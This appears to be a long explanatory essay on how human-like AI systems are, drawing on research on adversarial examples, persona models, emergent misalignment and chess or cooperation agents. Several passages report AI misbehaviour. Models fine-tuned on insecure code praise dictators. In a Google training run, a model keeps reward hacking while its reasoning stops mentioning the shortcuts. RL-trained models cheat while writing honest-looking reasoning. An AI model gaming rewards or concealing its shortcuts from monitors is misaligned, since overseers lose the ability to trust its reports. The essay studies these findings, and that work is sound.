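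Training on adversarial images makes networks harder to fool. It also makes their weaknesses more human-like, because the changes that still fool them often look meaningful to people. But in 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of just 74% on a standard test of small photographs altered to fool networks. They estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because the changes were larger than those in the panda example and some altered what the picture seemed to show.

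### Easy questions for language models

Adversarial images and the ring trick came from deliberate attacks. Language models also fail on simple questions that nobody optimised to fool them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 of these. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

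The questions come in families of four, each built around one original question. The researchers kept an original question only if people could answer it without special knowledge, at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and the failure looked absurd for an otherwise capable model.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

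Requiring consistency lowers any imperfect score. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get all four answers right only about 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes on easy questions too, and the exam's standard is that most people can do the tasks, not that they always get them right. Given several attempts, the best five models also got at least one correct answer in every family. Most of their remaining failures therefore look more like unreliable performance than a missing ability, unlike KataGo's repeated failures with rings.

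The exam is limited evidence of how human-like the models are, because the researchers looked for absurd failures when choosing the questions. It can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. An exam for people made only of questions that some people had got wrong and a computer could answer easily would make people look strange too.

### Would human illusions look as odd to a machine?

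People make many visual errors that a simple program would not. In a picture that the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are the same shade of grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. A program that compared the numbers in the image file would find that the shades match. People keep seeing a difference however long they look, even after they are told there is none.

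By the standards used for KataGo, this failure is strange because it recurs, more time doesn't cure it, and another kind of system avoids it easily. It also has a sensible cause. People usually need to know an object's colour, not how much light reaches the eye from it, so their visual system allows for shadows. This works well except in unusual pictures. KataGo's way of judging groups may be similar, since it works in almost every game not designed to exploit it.

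The comparison is a good argument against concluding from a bizarre mistake that a machine can't reason at all, but it doesn't weaken the case that the machine works differently from people. A machine that studied Adelson's picture could correctly infer that people don't judge brightness as it does, and people can likewise infer from the ring trick that the machine works differently from them.

People can, however, often work around an illusion. Someone who covers the rest of the checkerboard can confirm that the squares match, and will then give the right answer even though the squares still look different. A language model that can run code on an image could make the same check. KataGo cannot check itself in a comparable way, because its search depends on the faulty judgement.

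In 2024, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed vision-language models pictures that resembled well-known illusions but contained no illusion. The models often reported one anyway, perhaps because they recognised the type of picture and repeated what people usually write about it. Giving the same answer as people about a real illusion therefore doesn't show that a model experiences it as they do.

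## Whether learning from human text makes a model human-like

KataGo learned Go by playing itself, so there was little reason for its blind spots to match a person's. Language models start with trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, which many people take as a reason to expect them to think as we do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought produced the text.
2. The best way to predict the text is to model whatever produced it.
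3. A model that predicts the text well therefore comes to think in human ways.

The first claim is mostly true, although web pages also contain stock prices, sensor readings and a growing amount of AI writing, and a news story depends on events as well as on the reporter. The last step relies on the unstated assumption that modelling a way of thinking amounts to thinking that way. But it is possible to predict a process without undergoing it, as a doctor does when predicting the course of a patient's fever.

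### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky challenged the argument that learning from human text makes a model human-like, pointing out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors. The author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,051, 83, 97". A model that has read only "8,051" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. That takes more work than multiplying them, and for large enough primes nobody has a practical way to do it. Hash functions, which turn any text into a random-looking string of characters, are a more extreme case because cryptographers design them to be easy to calculate and extremely hard to reverse. An author can write a hash followed by the text it came from just by running the function on that text,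 but a model that has read only the hash has to reverse the function to predict the text.

Pretraining uses the same logarithmic penalty that Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur's predictions, so it rewards a model that can work out the text behind a hash. If that text is equally likely to be any of a million passwords, a model that can only guess gives the right one a probability of one in a million, for a penalty of 13.8. A model that could work out the password would have a penalty near zero. Pretraining therefore continues to favour improvement after a model has matched the abilities of everyone who wrote the training text.

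Yudkowsky also gives the example of scientists, who learn their results by running an experiment, while a model reading their paper has to predict those results from the earlier sections. In another of his examples, an author may spend days revising a page, but a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of calculation steps. Even if the model predicts the page perfectly, it can't have done so by drafting and revising as the author did.

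Yudkowsky concludes that the task is different from being human and harder, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do. Commenters on the post objected that its examples concern the task models are trained on, while its title makes a claim about what models are. One added that whether models think differently depends on whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. People also face tasks with no upper limit, such as predicting what their eyes will see next. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors of sensory data at the same level of description at which AI is a predictor of tokens. This doesn't mean that people think only about their next sensation.

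These objections seem right about what a training task can establish. The hash example shows that perfect prediction would take more than human abilities, but no existing model reverses hashes, and the example reveals little about how a model predicts an ordinary conversation. A network with limited capacity improves its predictions most by learning what is common in its training text, and much of that is everyday human reasoning. But a model may use an unfamiliar method even when a human one would work. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text included many explanations of how to carry the 1, and the model could repeat them, but it added numbers in another way.

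### Playing a drunk while sober

An actor who plays a drunk slurs and staggers but has to be sober to remember the lines and fall in the right place. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison, in which an actress who knows someone well enough could predict and perform their mistakes without being equally prone to error.

Suppose a pupil multiplying 17 by 24 forgets the first carry one time in four and writes 388 instead of 408. The best prediction gives 408 a probability of 75% and 388 a probability of 25%. To predict as well for numbers it hasn't seen before, a model has to calculate both the correct answer and the one the pupil would get by forgetting the carry. It must therefore contain something like the pupil's method, including the flaw, but it never forgets anything itself. Similarly, Centaur predicted how many digits people would remember, but could itself repeat 256.

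The comparison to an actor works less well for reasoning than for drunkenness. An actor can show an audience the outward signs of drunkenness without being drunk. But an actor who plays a mathematician and has to answer any question the audience asks must solve real problems, although not necessarily by human methods.

Staying in character for a long time may also require some of the character's inner structure. To be convincing, an actor who improvises the part of a jealous husband for a week has to keep track of what the husband knows, whom he suspects and what he fears, and use this to decide what he does next. Keeping track of these things then has many of the same effects on the actor's behavior that jealousy has on a real husband's. The actor still has a life and wishes outside the part, and can stop. It is disputed whether anything in a language model corresponds to the actor, as distinct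 from the part.

### Concepts that are there from the start

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), gives a different reason to expect some likeness. Because pretraining comes first, a model already has some grasp of what "helpful" and "honest" mean when developers start training it to be both. Our ancestors, by contrast, could not have evolved a desire to maximise their reproductive fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks training is more likely to build motives out of concepts the model already has.

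Studies of models' internal states suggest that later training reuses much of what pretraining built. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, at various points in pretraining and added them to the activity of the finished model. Even vectors from early in pretraining changed how strongly the finished model showed the trait. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to read from the internal states of models that have had only pretraining as from those of models trained further.

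This evidence is about representation, and it doesn't settle what procedure a model follows or what motivates it. Carlsmith also thinks that if we understood how current models make decisions, we might well find their motivations strange. But he warns against calling a model alien just because its behaviour comes from a tangle of circuits, since human behaviour does too. He would rather compare overall patterns of behaviour, including how they carry over to new situations. That is reasonable if the concern is what an AI will do, but it leaves open whether the AI goes through the same steps as a person.

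### Models as players of characters

A model predicting the text of a letter, unlike the person writing it, has to infer who the writer is from the words so far. A good guess about the writer's age, mood and opinions will improve its predictions. Several researchers have built on this idea by describing language models as speaking through personas, meaning characters with fairly stable traits.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to build a chat system. The developer puts a short script before the user's first message, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script with whatever such a character would plausibly say. This can explain some of the model's false statements. If training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, the model may confidently name France as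 the champions, because a well-informed person would have said so after the 2018 tournament.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser. They suggest that it keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. Suppose the model is the first player and has said that its object is an animal, has stripes and is larger than a dog. If the user gives up, the model might answer that it was a zebra. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might say a tiger. Both fit the earlier answers, because the model never chose an object and only kept its answers consistent. They note that a model could avoid this by writing the object down in hidden text, which today's reasoning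 models can do.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own. On their view, a user who provokes it into making threats hasn't uncovered its true self, because it is "role-play all the way down". But if the model can send email, a threat from a role-played blackmailer reaches its target just as a real one would. They accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "moot". Their argument was mainly about models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't simply be applied to current systems.

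Three Anthropic researchers extended the idea to current assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They point to behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train:

- Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".
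- A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.
- When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

These cases are good evidence that the models draw on characters from their training text, but the models resemble people in an odd way. A human mind running a vending business from inside a computer would notice that it had no blazer, and the character in the paperclip case wasn't human.

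Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a monster wearing the character as a mask for its own purposes. If the model plays the character convincingly, its behaviour would look much the same in both cases.

### Training on insecure code

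In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered something that works as a test of the persona account. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

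How often the misalignment appeared depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, didn't show it.

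The teaching result is especially informative because the code was nearly the same but implied something different about whoever wrote it. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a careful assistant leaves a security flaw in 1% of its programs and a malicious one in 50%. One flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to 96%. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the odds don't change.

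Training adjusts a model's weights and doesn't carry out this calculation. If the calculation were accurate, 6,000 flawed programs should have left no doubt that the Assistant was malicious, yet most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless. A malicious character might often behave well, but the calculation explains the direction of the change better than its size.

The result looks human-like because the model seems to make the same connections that people do. People also think that someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely to be cruel or dishonest elsewhere, and they change their minds if they learn that the customer requested it. Yet the result surprised researchers because, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" are quite different concepts,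 so nobody describing the training data would have thought to predict the behaviour.

Imagining a person in the model's place would also have led to the wrong prediction. A programmer who spends a month practising bad code doesn't usually come to admire dictators, because the programmer already has a settled character and the new habit changes only a small part of it. The model's change is more like what happens when a reader learns late in a novel that a pleasant character has been poisoning people, and reinterprets everything about that character. People do make this kind of inference about others, but seldom about themselves.

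### Does a persona explain it?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in many other settings. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects had similar effects, as did using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a worked example. Its success suggested to the researchers that the model already had a representation of the bad character and the training only had to activate it. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

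They then compared GPT-4o's internal states before and after training on wrong answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested the effect of increasing or reducing each one. The one they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also reversed the misalignment.

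Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the features that caused misalignment. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for those most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A misaligned model may therefore resemble villains in stories more than real people who do harm, whose motives are usually less dramatic.

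Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed the part of the activity that differed throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. When he added the part that differed to the model without training it on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

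This is strong evidence that the structure matters, but it comes from a single model, and removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The model's answers also didn't show the contrast between insecure and educational code. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

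*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that a model trained on harmful examples switches to an evil persona. The researchers took 822 real user prompts and measured how far each was from the harmful training examples in the original model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. This pattern did not appear when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character. The format of the training data also mattered, since rewriting bad advice as computer code with the same content roughly halved the misalignment on average.

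These results count against a complete change of character, which should have made the model about equally malicious everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training strengthens villain-like states mostly in situations that resemble the training data. For three of the four training sets, the prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern because open-ended prompts give a model more room to say something evil.

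Findings conflict more sharply on whether all misaligned models share one internal cause. Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined. Li and colleagues compared the overall changes in internal activity that different training sets produced, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In one model, the changes from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The two groups used different models and methods, which may account for some of the disagreement.

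Misalignment is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could be made misaligned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. A mixed profile doesn't rule out a persona, since a person's cruelty, dishonesty and recklessness can also vary separately, but it makes "the model became evil" a poor description of what changed.

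### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

When reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, nothing in the training keeps the written reasoning readable.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. During this training, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became longer and harder to read, and often mixed languages. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek said this reward slightly reduced performance.

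Bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing them doesn't in itself make a model unlike a person. R1-Zero had learned from text in several languages, and its score didn't penalise switching between them. Training the model to stop switching slightly reduced its performance, which could mean that the mixture was useful, or just that the model now had two things to optimise.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published transcripts of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model. The model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where their ordinary meanings made little sense. Carlsmith writes that the transcripts gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, but says how to interpret them is an open question.

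The words could be a private shorthand, in which "overshadow" has come to stand for some useful step, or they could be verbal habits with no function. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing, so a useless word can become common if it happens to appear alongside good answers. Deleting the words would make the model's answers worse only if the words are shorthand.

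Arun Jose ran a related test in a 2025 study of 14 reasoning models. Most of them, apart from Claude models, wrote some reasoning that was hard to follow and then gave a clear final answer. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions. When Jose made a model continue from only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped it reach the answer. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its more readable attempts were neither more nor less accurate. A model may therefore rely on unreadable passages within one attempt without needing them to solve the problem.

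A model could develop a useful private shorthand without changing how it reasons. A journalist who learns shorthand writes notes that few people can read, but doesn't reason differently. Researchers have traced models' internal activity for addition and rhyme. To find out whether reinforcement learning changes a model's procedure, they would have to trace that activity before and after the training.

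### When the text changes and the behaviour doesn't

Training can also make a model's reasoning look better without improving what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

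Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

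If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse.

In a similar run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the penalized run. The comparison doesn't show whether the model still went through the same steps internally without writing them down, or learned to take shortcuts without using the written reasoning at all.

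A person who is punished for talking about cheating may also keep cheating and stop talking about it, so the behaviour is human-like, but it may arise differently in a model. The person anticipates punishment and decides to keep quiet. Training can produce the same behaviour without any such decision, by making penalised sentences less likely and high-scoring solutions more likely.

Pressure to keep the text ordinary can have a similar effect. Developers often prevent a model from drifting too far during reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from its score:

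adjusted score = score − β × *D*

Here *D* measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The original model learned mostly from human writing, so the penalty favours reasoning that reads like human writing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested openly available models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

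## Predicting an AI by thinking of it as a person

A model's description of its reasoning can be a poor guide to what it does, so people who rely on AI systems need other ways to predict them. The most natural way is to ask what a person would do.

### Three ways to predict a mind

A goalkeeper facing a penalty may ask, "Where would I shoot?" This method uses one's own mind as a model of someone else's. It requires no theory of how minds work, but it succeeds only if both minds would make the same decision in the same situation, so they need similar motivations. If the decision depends on reasoning that could go wrong, they must also reason in similar ways, or the imagined mistakes won't match the real ones.

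The philosopher Daniel Dennett described another method, the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and what it wants, and expects it to do whatever best serves those wants. The method can work even if the system's goals and procedures are quite unlike a person's. But the predictor has to identify the goals and express them in familiar concepts, so it helps if the system represents things somewhat as people do.

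The remaining way to predict a system's behavior is to know how it works. This doesn't require the system to resemble us, just as we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without imagining being one. It would work for the small network that adds by rotation, but nobody understands a large language model nearly so well.

Imagining yourself in someone's place can lead to a different prediction than reasoning from their goals. For example, a clerk might work carefully only to win a supervisor's approval. A conscientious colleague who imagined being the clerk would expect the same care after the supervisor left, while one who reasoned from the clerk's desire for approval would expect less.

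Past behaviour helps with all three methods but can't replace them. A new case differs from the old ones in some way, and the predictor has to judge whether the difference matters.

### Knowing who will win

On the usual chess rating scale, a player with a lead of *d* points can expect to score this many points per game, counting a draw as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess engine rated 800 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of about 99%. An onlooker can therefore be almost certain that the engine will win without knowing what it will play next. Anyone who could always predict the engine's next move could play as well as the engine.

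The intentional stance predicts the result of a game better than the moves because many different sequences of moves lead to a win. It predicts a move well only when one option is plainly best, such as recapturing a queen. It also depends on the engine being competent in the position. It would have wrongly predicted that KataGo would defend its rings of stones, as a rational player would.

Imagining oneself in the engine's place works much less well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often the chess engine Stockfish chose the same move as people in online games. The best version tested matched 41% of the moves of players rated around 1,900 and about 36% for players rated around 1,100. A player who predicted that Stockfish would make the same move they did would therefore have been right equally often. People could probably do better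 than this, since the moves came from fairly fast games and someone trying to predict Stockfish could think for longer.

### Maia, a program that plays like people

Chess websites make engines easier to beat by limiting how far ahead they look, but an engine weakened this way can lose as often as a person and still make quite different mistakes. In the study, stronger versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than weaker versions did. The researchers also tested Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at different stages of its training. One version matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

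The researchers then built Maia, which uses a network like AlphaZero's but learned to predict the next move in human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different narrow rating range. Each version was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated near that range. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

The table shows the share of human moves that the best version of each program matched in three separate tests.

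| Program | 2020 test | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 41.1% | 40.4% | not tested |
| Leela | 46.0% | 44.5% | not tested |
| Maia | 52.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Allie | | | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | | | 57.1% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different games and the 2020 figures are for the rating range that suited each program best. A perfect score is impossible, since two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

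The 2024 figures come from *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. The original networks could predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next level up would miss it, and players at the level above that would find it again. The probability they assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of a sample of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

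Searching ahead made the original Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves. A different kind of search slightly improved the predictions of Allie, a later program by another group.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the design behind Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. They also used it in the chess engine Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The same kind of network can therefore learn to imitate ordinary players well or to play far better than any person, depending on whether it trains on human games or on an engine's games against itself. This makes it hard to predict from a network's design alone how human its play will be.

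### When the clock runs down

Maia-3's training data and the 2020 and 2026 tests all left out the moves players made after first dropping below 30 seconds on the clock, which is when people play worst.

In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on human games, including moves made with little time left. Only one network was given each player's remaining time as input. On average, people's moves were 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than a chess engine's best move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 worse when they had less than 5%. With less than 5% left, the network without the time input played about 15 centipawns better than people, while the network with it came within 1.4 centipawns of their level.

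To check that the clock caused the difference, Dziwniel and Lu changed only the time information given to the network. In positions where people were short of time, their blunder rate was 11.6%, and the network's was 11.4% with the correct clock. With a clock showing plenty of time, the network's rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%.

Without the clock, the network closely resembled people on average, but only because it played slightly worse than they did when they had time and better when they didn't. A high average match can hide such a difference unless the test separates the two conditions.

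### Partners who expect a copy of themselves

A program can also fail by treating people as if they were like it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it.

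Self-play had produced very strong players of competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues argued that a program can safely overestimate an opponent, while overestimating a partner in a cooperative game can lead to a low score. In their competitive example, the program chooses a move that earns 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the program chooses a move that would earn both players 8 points if the partner replied well, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

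Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Others trained with a simple model of a human player, based on about 16 games between people in each kitchen. Then 60 people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the remaining two.

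In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In another, they moved around the kitchen in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Some people learned an agent's habits and kept out of its path. They were predicting the agent from how it worked. If they had imagined themselves in its place, they would have expected it to step aside.

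### Cooperation without human examples

This seems to suggest that agents have to learn from people to work well with them. But Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn to work in many different kitchens.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, with a generator that could produce about 10^17 kitchens. The paper explains the idea with a simpler game, in which a red agent and a blue agent score by going to different green squares. If the squares never move, the pair can learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down. Red then fails with a partner that has learned the opposite rule. When the starting points and squares change every game, no such rule works, so each agent has to respond to what the other does. In Overcooked,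 agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen, and people rated them as more cooperative.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens used in training. They first trained a group of agents by self-play in many kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other kinds of agent. It had never trained in the two kitchens used for the test, while four of the others had.

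Varying the surroundings during training wasn't always enough. In another game, two agents had to meet at the same goal. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the positions were unfamiliar.

None of these later agents learned from human games. They could work with people because their training had discouraged them from relying on a partner who behaved exactly as they did. An AI can therefore cooperate with people without being like them, if it can adjust to them.

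### What one answer suggests about the next

People who use language models see a few answers and have to guess what else the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function.

They give an example of how a more capable model can be worse to rely on. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user might sensibly limit the first model to arithmetic, where it is always right. After seeing the second do advanced calculus, the user might trust it with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model will be wrong a third of the time.

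The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. People then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. A wrong answer was more likely to change people's minds than a right one.

The researchers used these data to train a small language model to estimate people's confidence, and compared the estimates with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the confidence that a model will be right, the score for each question is

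*b* if the model is right, or *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

A larger *α* gives mistakes more weight. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), so the threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
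|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident where mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference at 99% is very small, though. With *α* = 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubted, on average, that the model would get those questions right. They would have been about 62% confident that GPT-4's wrong answers were right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's. Because the score is an average over mistakes, it hardly depends on how many a model makes. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4's remaining mistakes were no easier to foresee than Alpaca's.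 It is weaker evidence that people would be safer with Alpaca.

Some of the mistakes would surprise anyone who thought of the AI as a person. Llama-2 correctly identified which position one footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two simple stories described something clearly wrong.

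### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A person can often explain a decision in a way that helps others predict the next one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations do the same, in a small study where 28 people predicted its answers to follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

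Asking models to describe themselves isn't a good way to predict their behaviour either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about their own tendencies with their measured behaviour, including how often they flattered users or took shortcuts. The self-descriptions had an average predictive score of 0.04, where zero means no predictive value. The average behaviour of other models scored 0.53. Observing similar models may therefore be a better way to predict how a model will behave than asking it.

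People's forecasts also lean towards what they hope for. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted which traits it would show. Their predictions of empathy correlated fairly well with the measured differences (0.68), but overall they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. The study measured the traits from the model's internal activity, which may not perfectly match how it would behave with a user.

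The intentional stance does better, at least for stronger models. Suppose a model has to cancel a picnic if the chance of rain is above 60%. If it estimates the chance at 70%, it should cancel to be consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from its probability estimates and used them to predict its decisions, then did the reverse. The relationship was weak and noisy for weaker models, but stronger models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever an inferred belief passed a threshold. So as models improve, treating them as rational agents may predict their behavior better, even if their internal steps remain unfamiliar.

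### Likeness as generalising the way people expect

Carlsmith suggests that, in the sense that matters for safety, successfully carrying good behaviour over to new situations is "effectively what 'human-like-ness' consists in". An image classifier that recognises cats in unfamiliar photographs would meet this standard for cats, whatever steps it uses.

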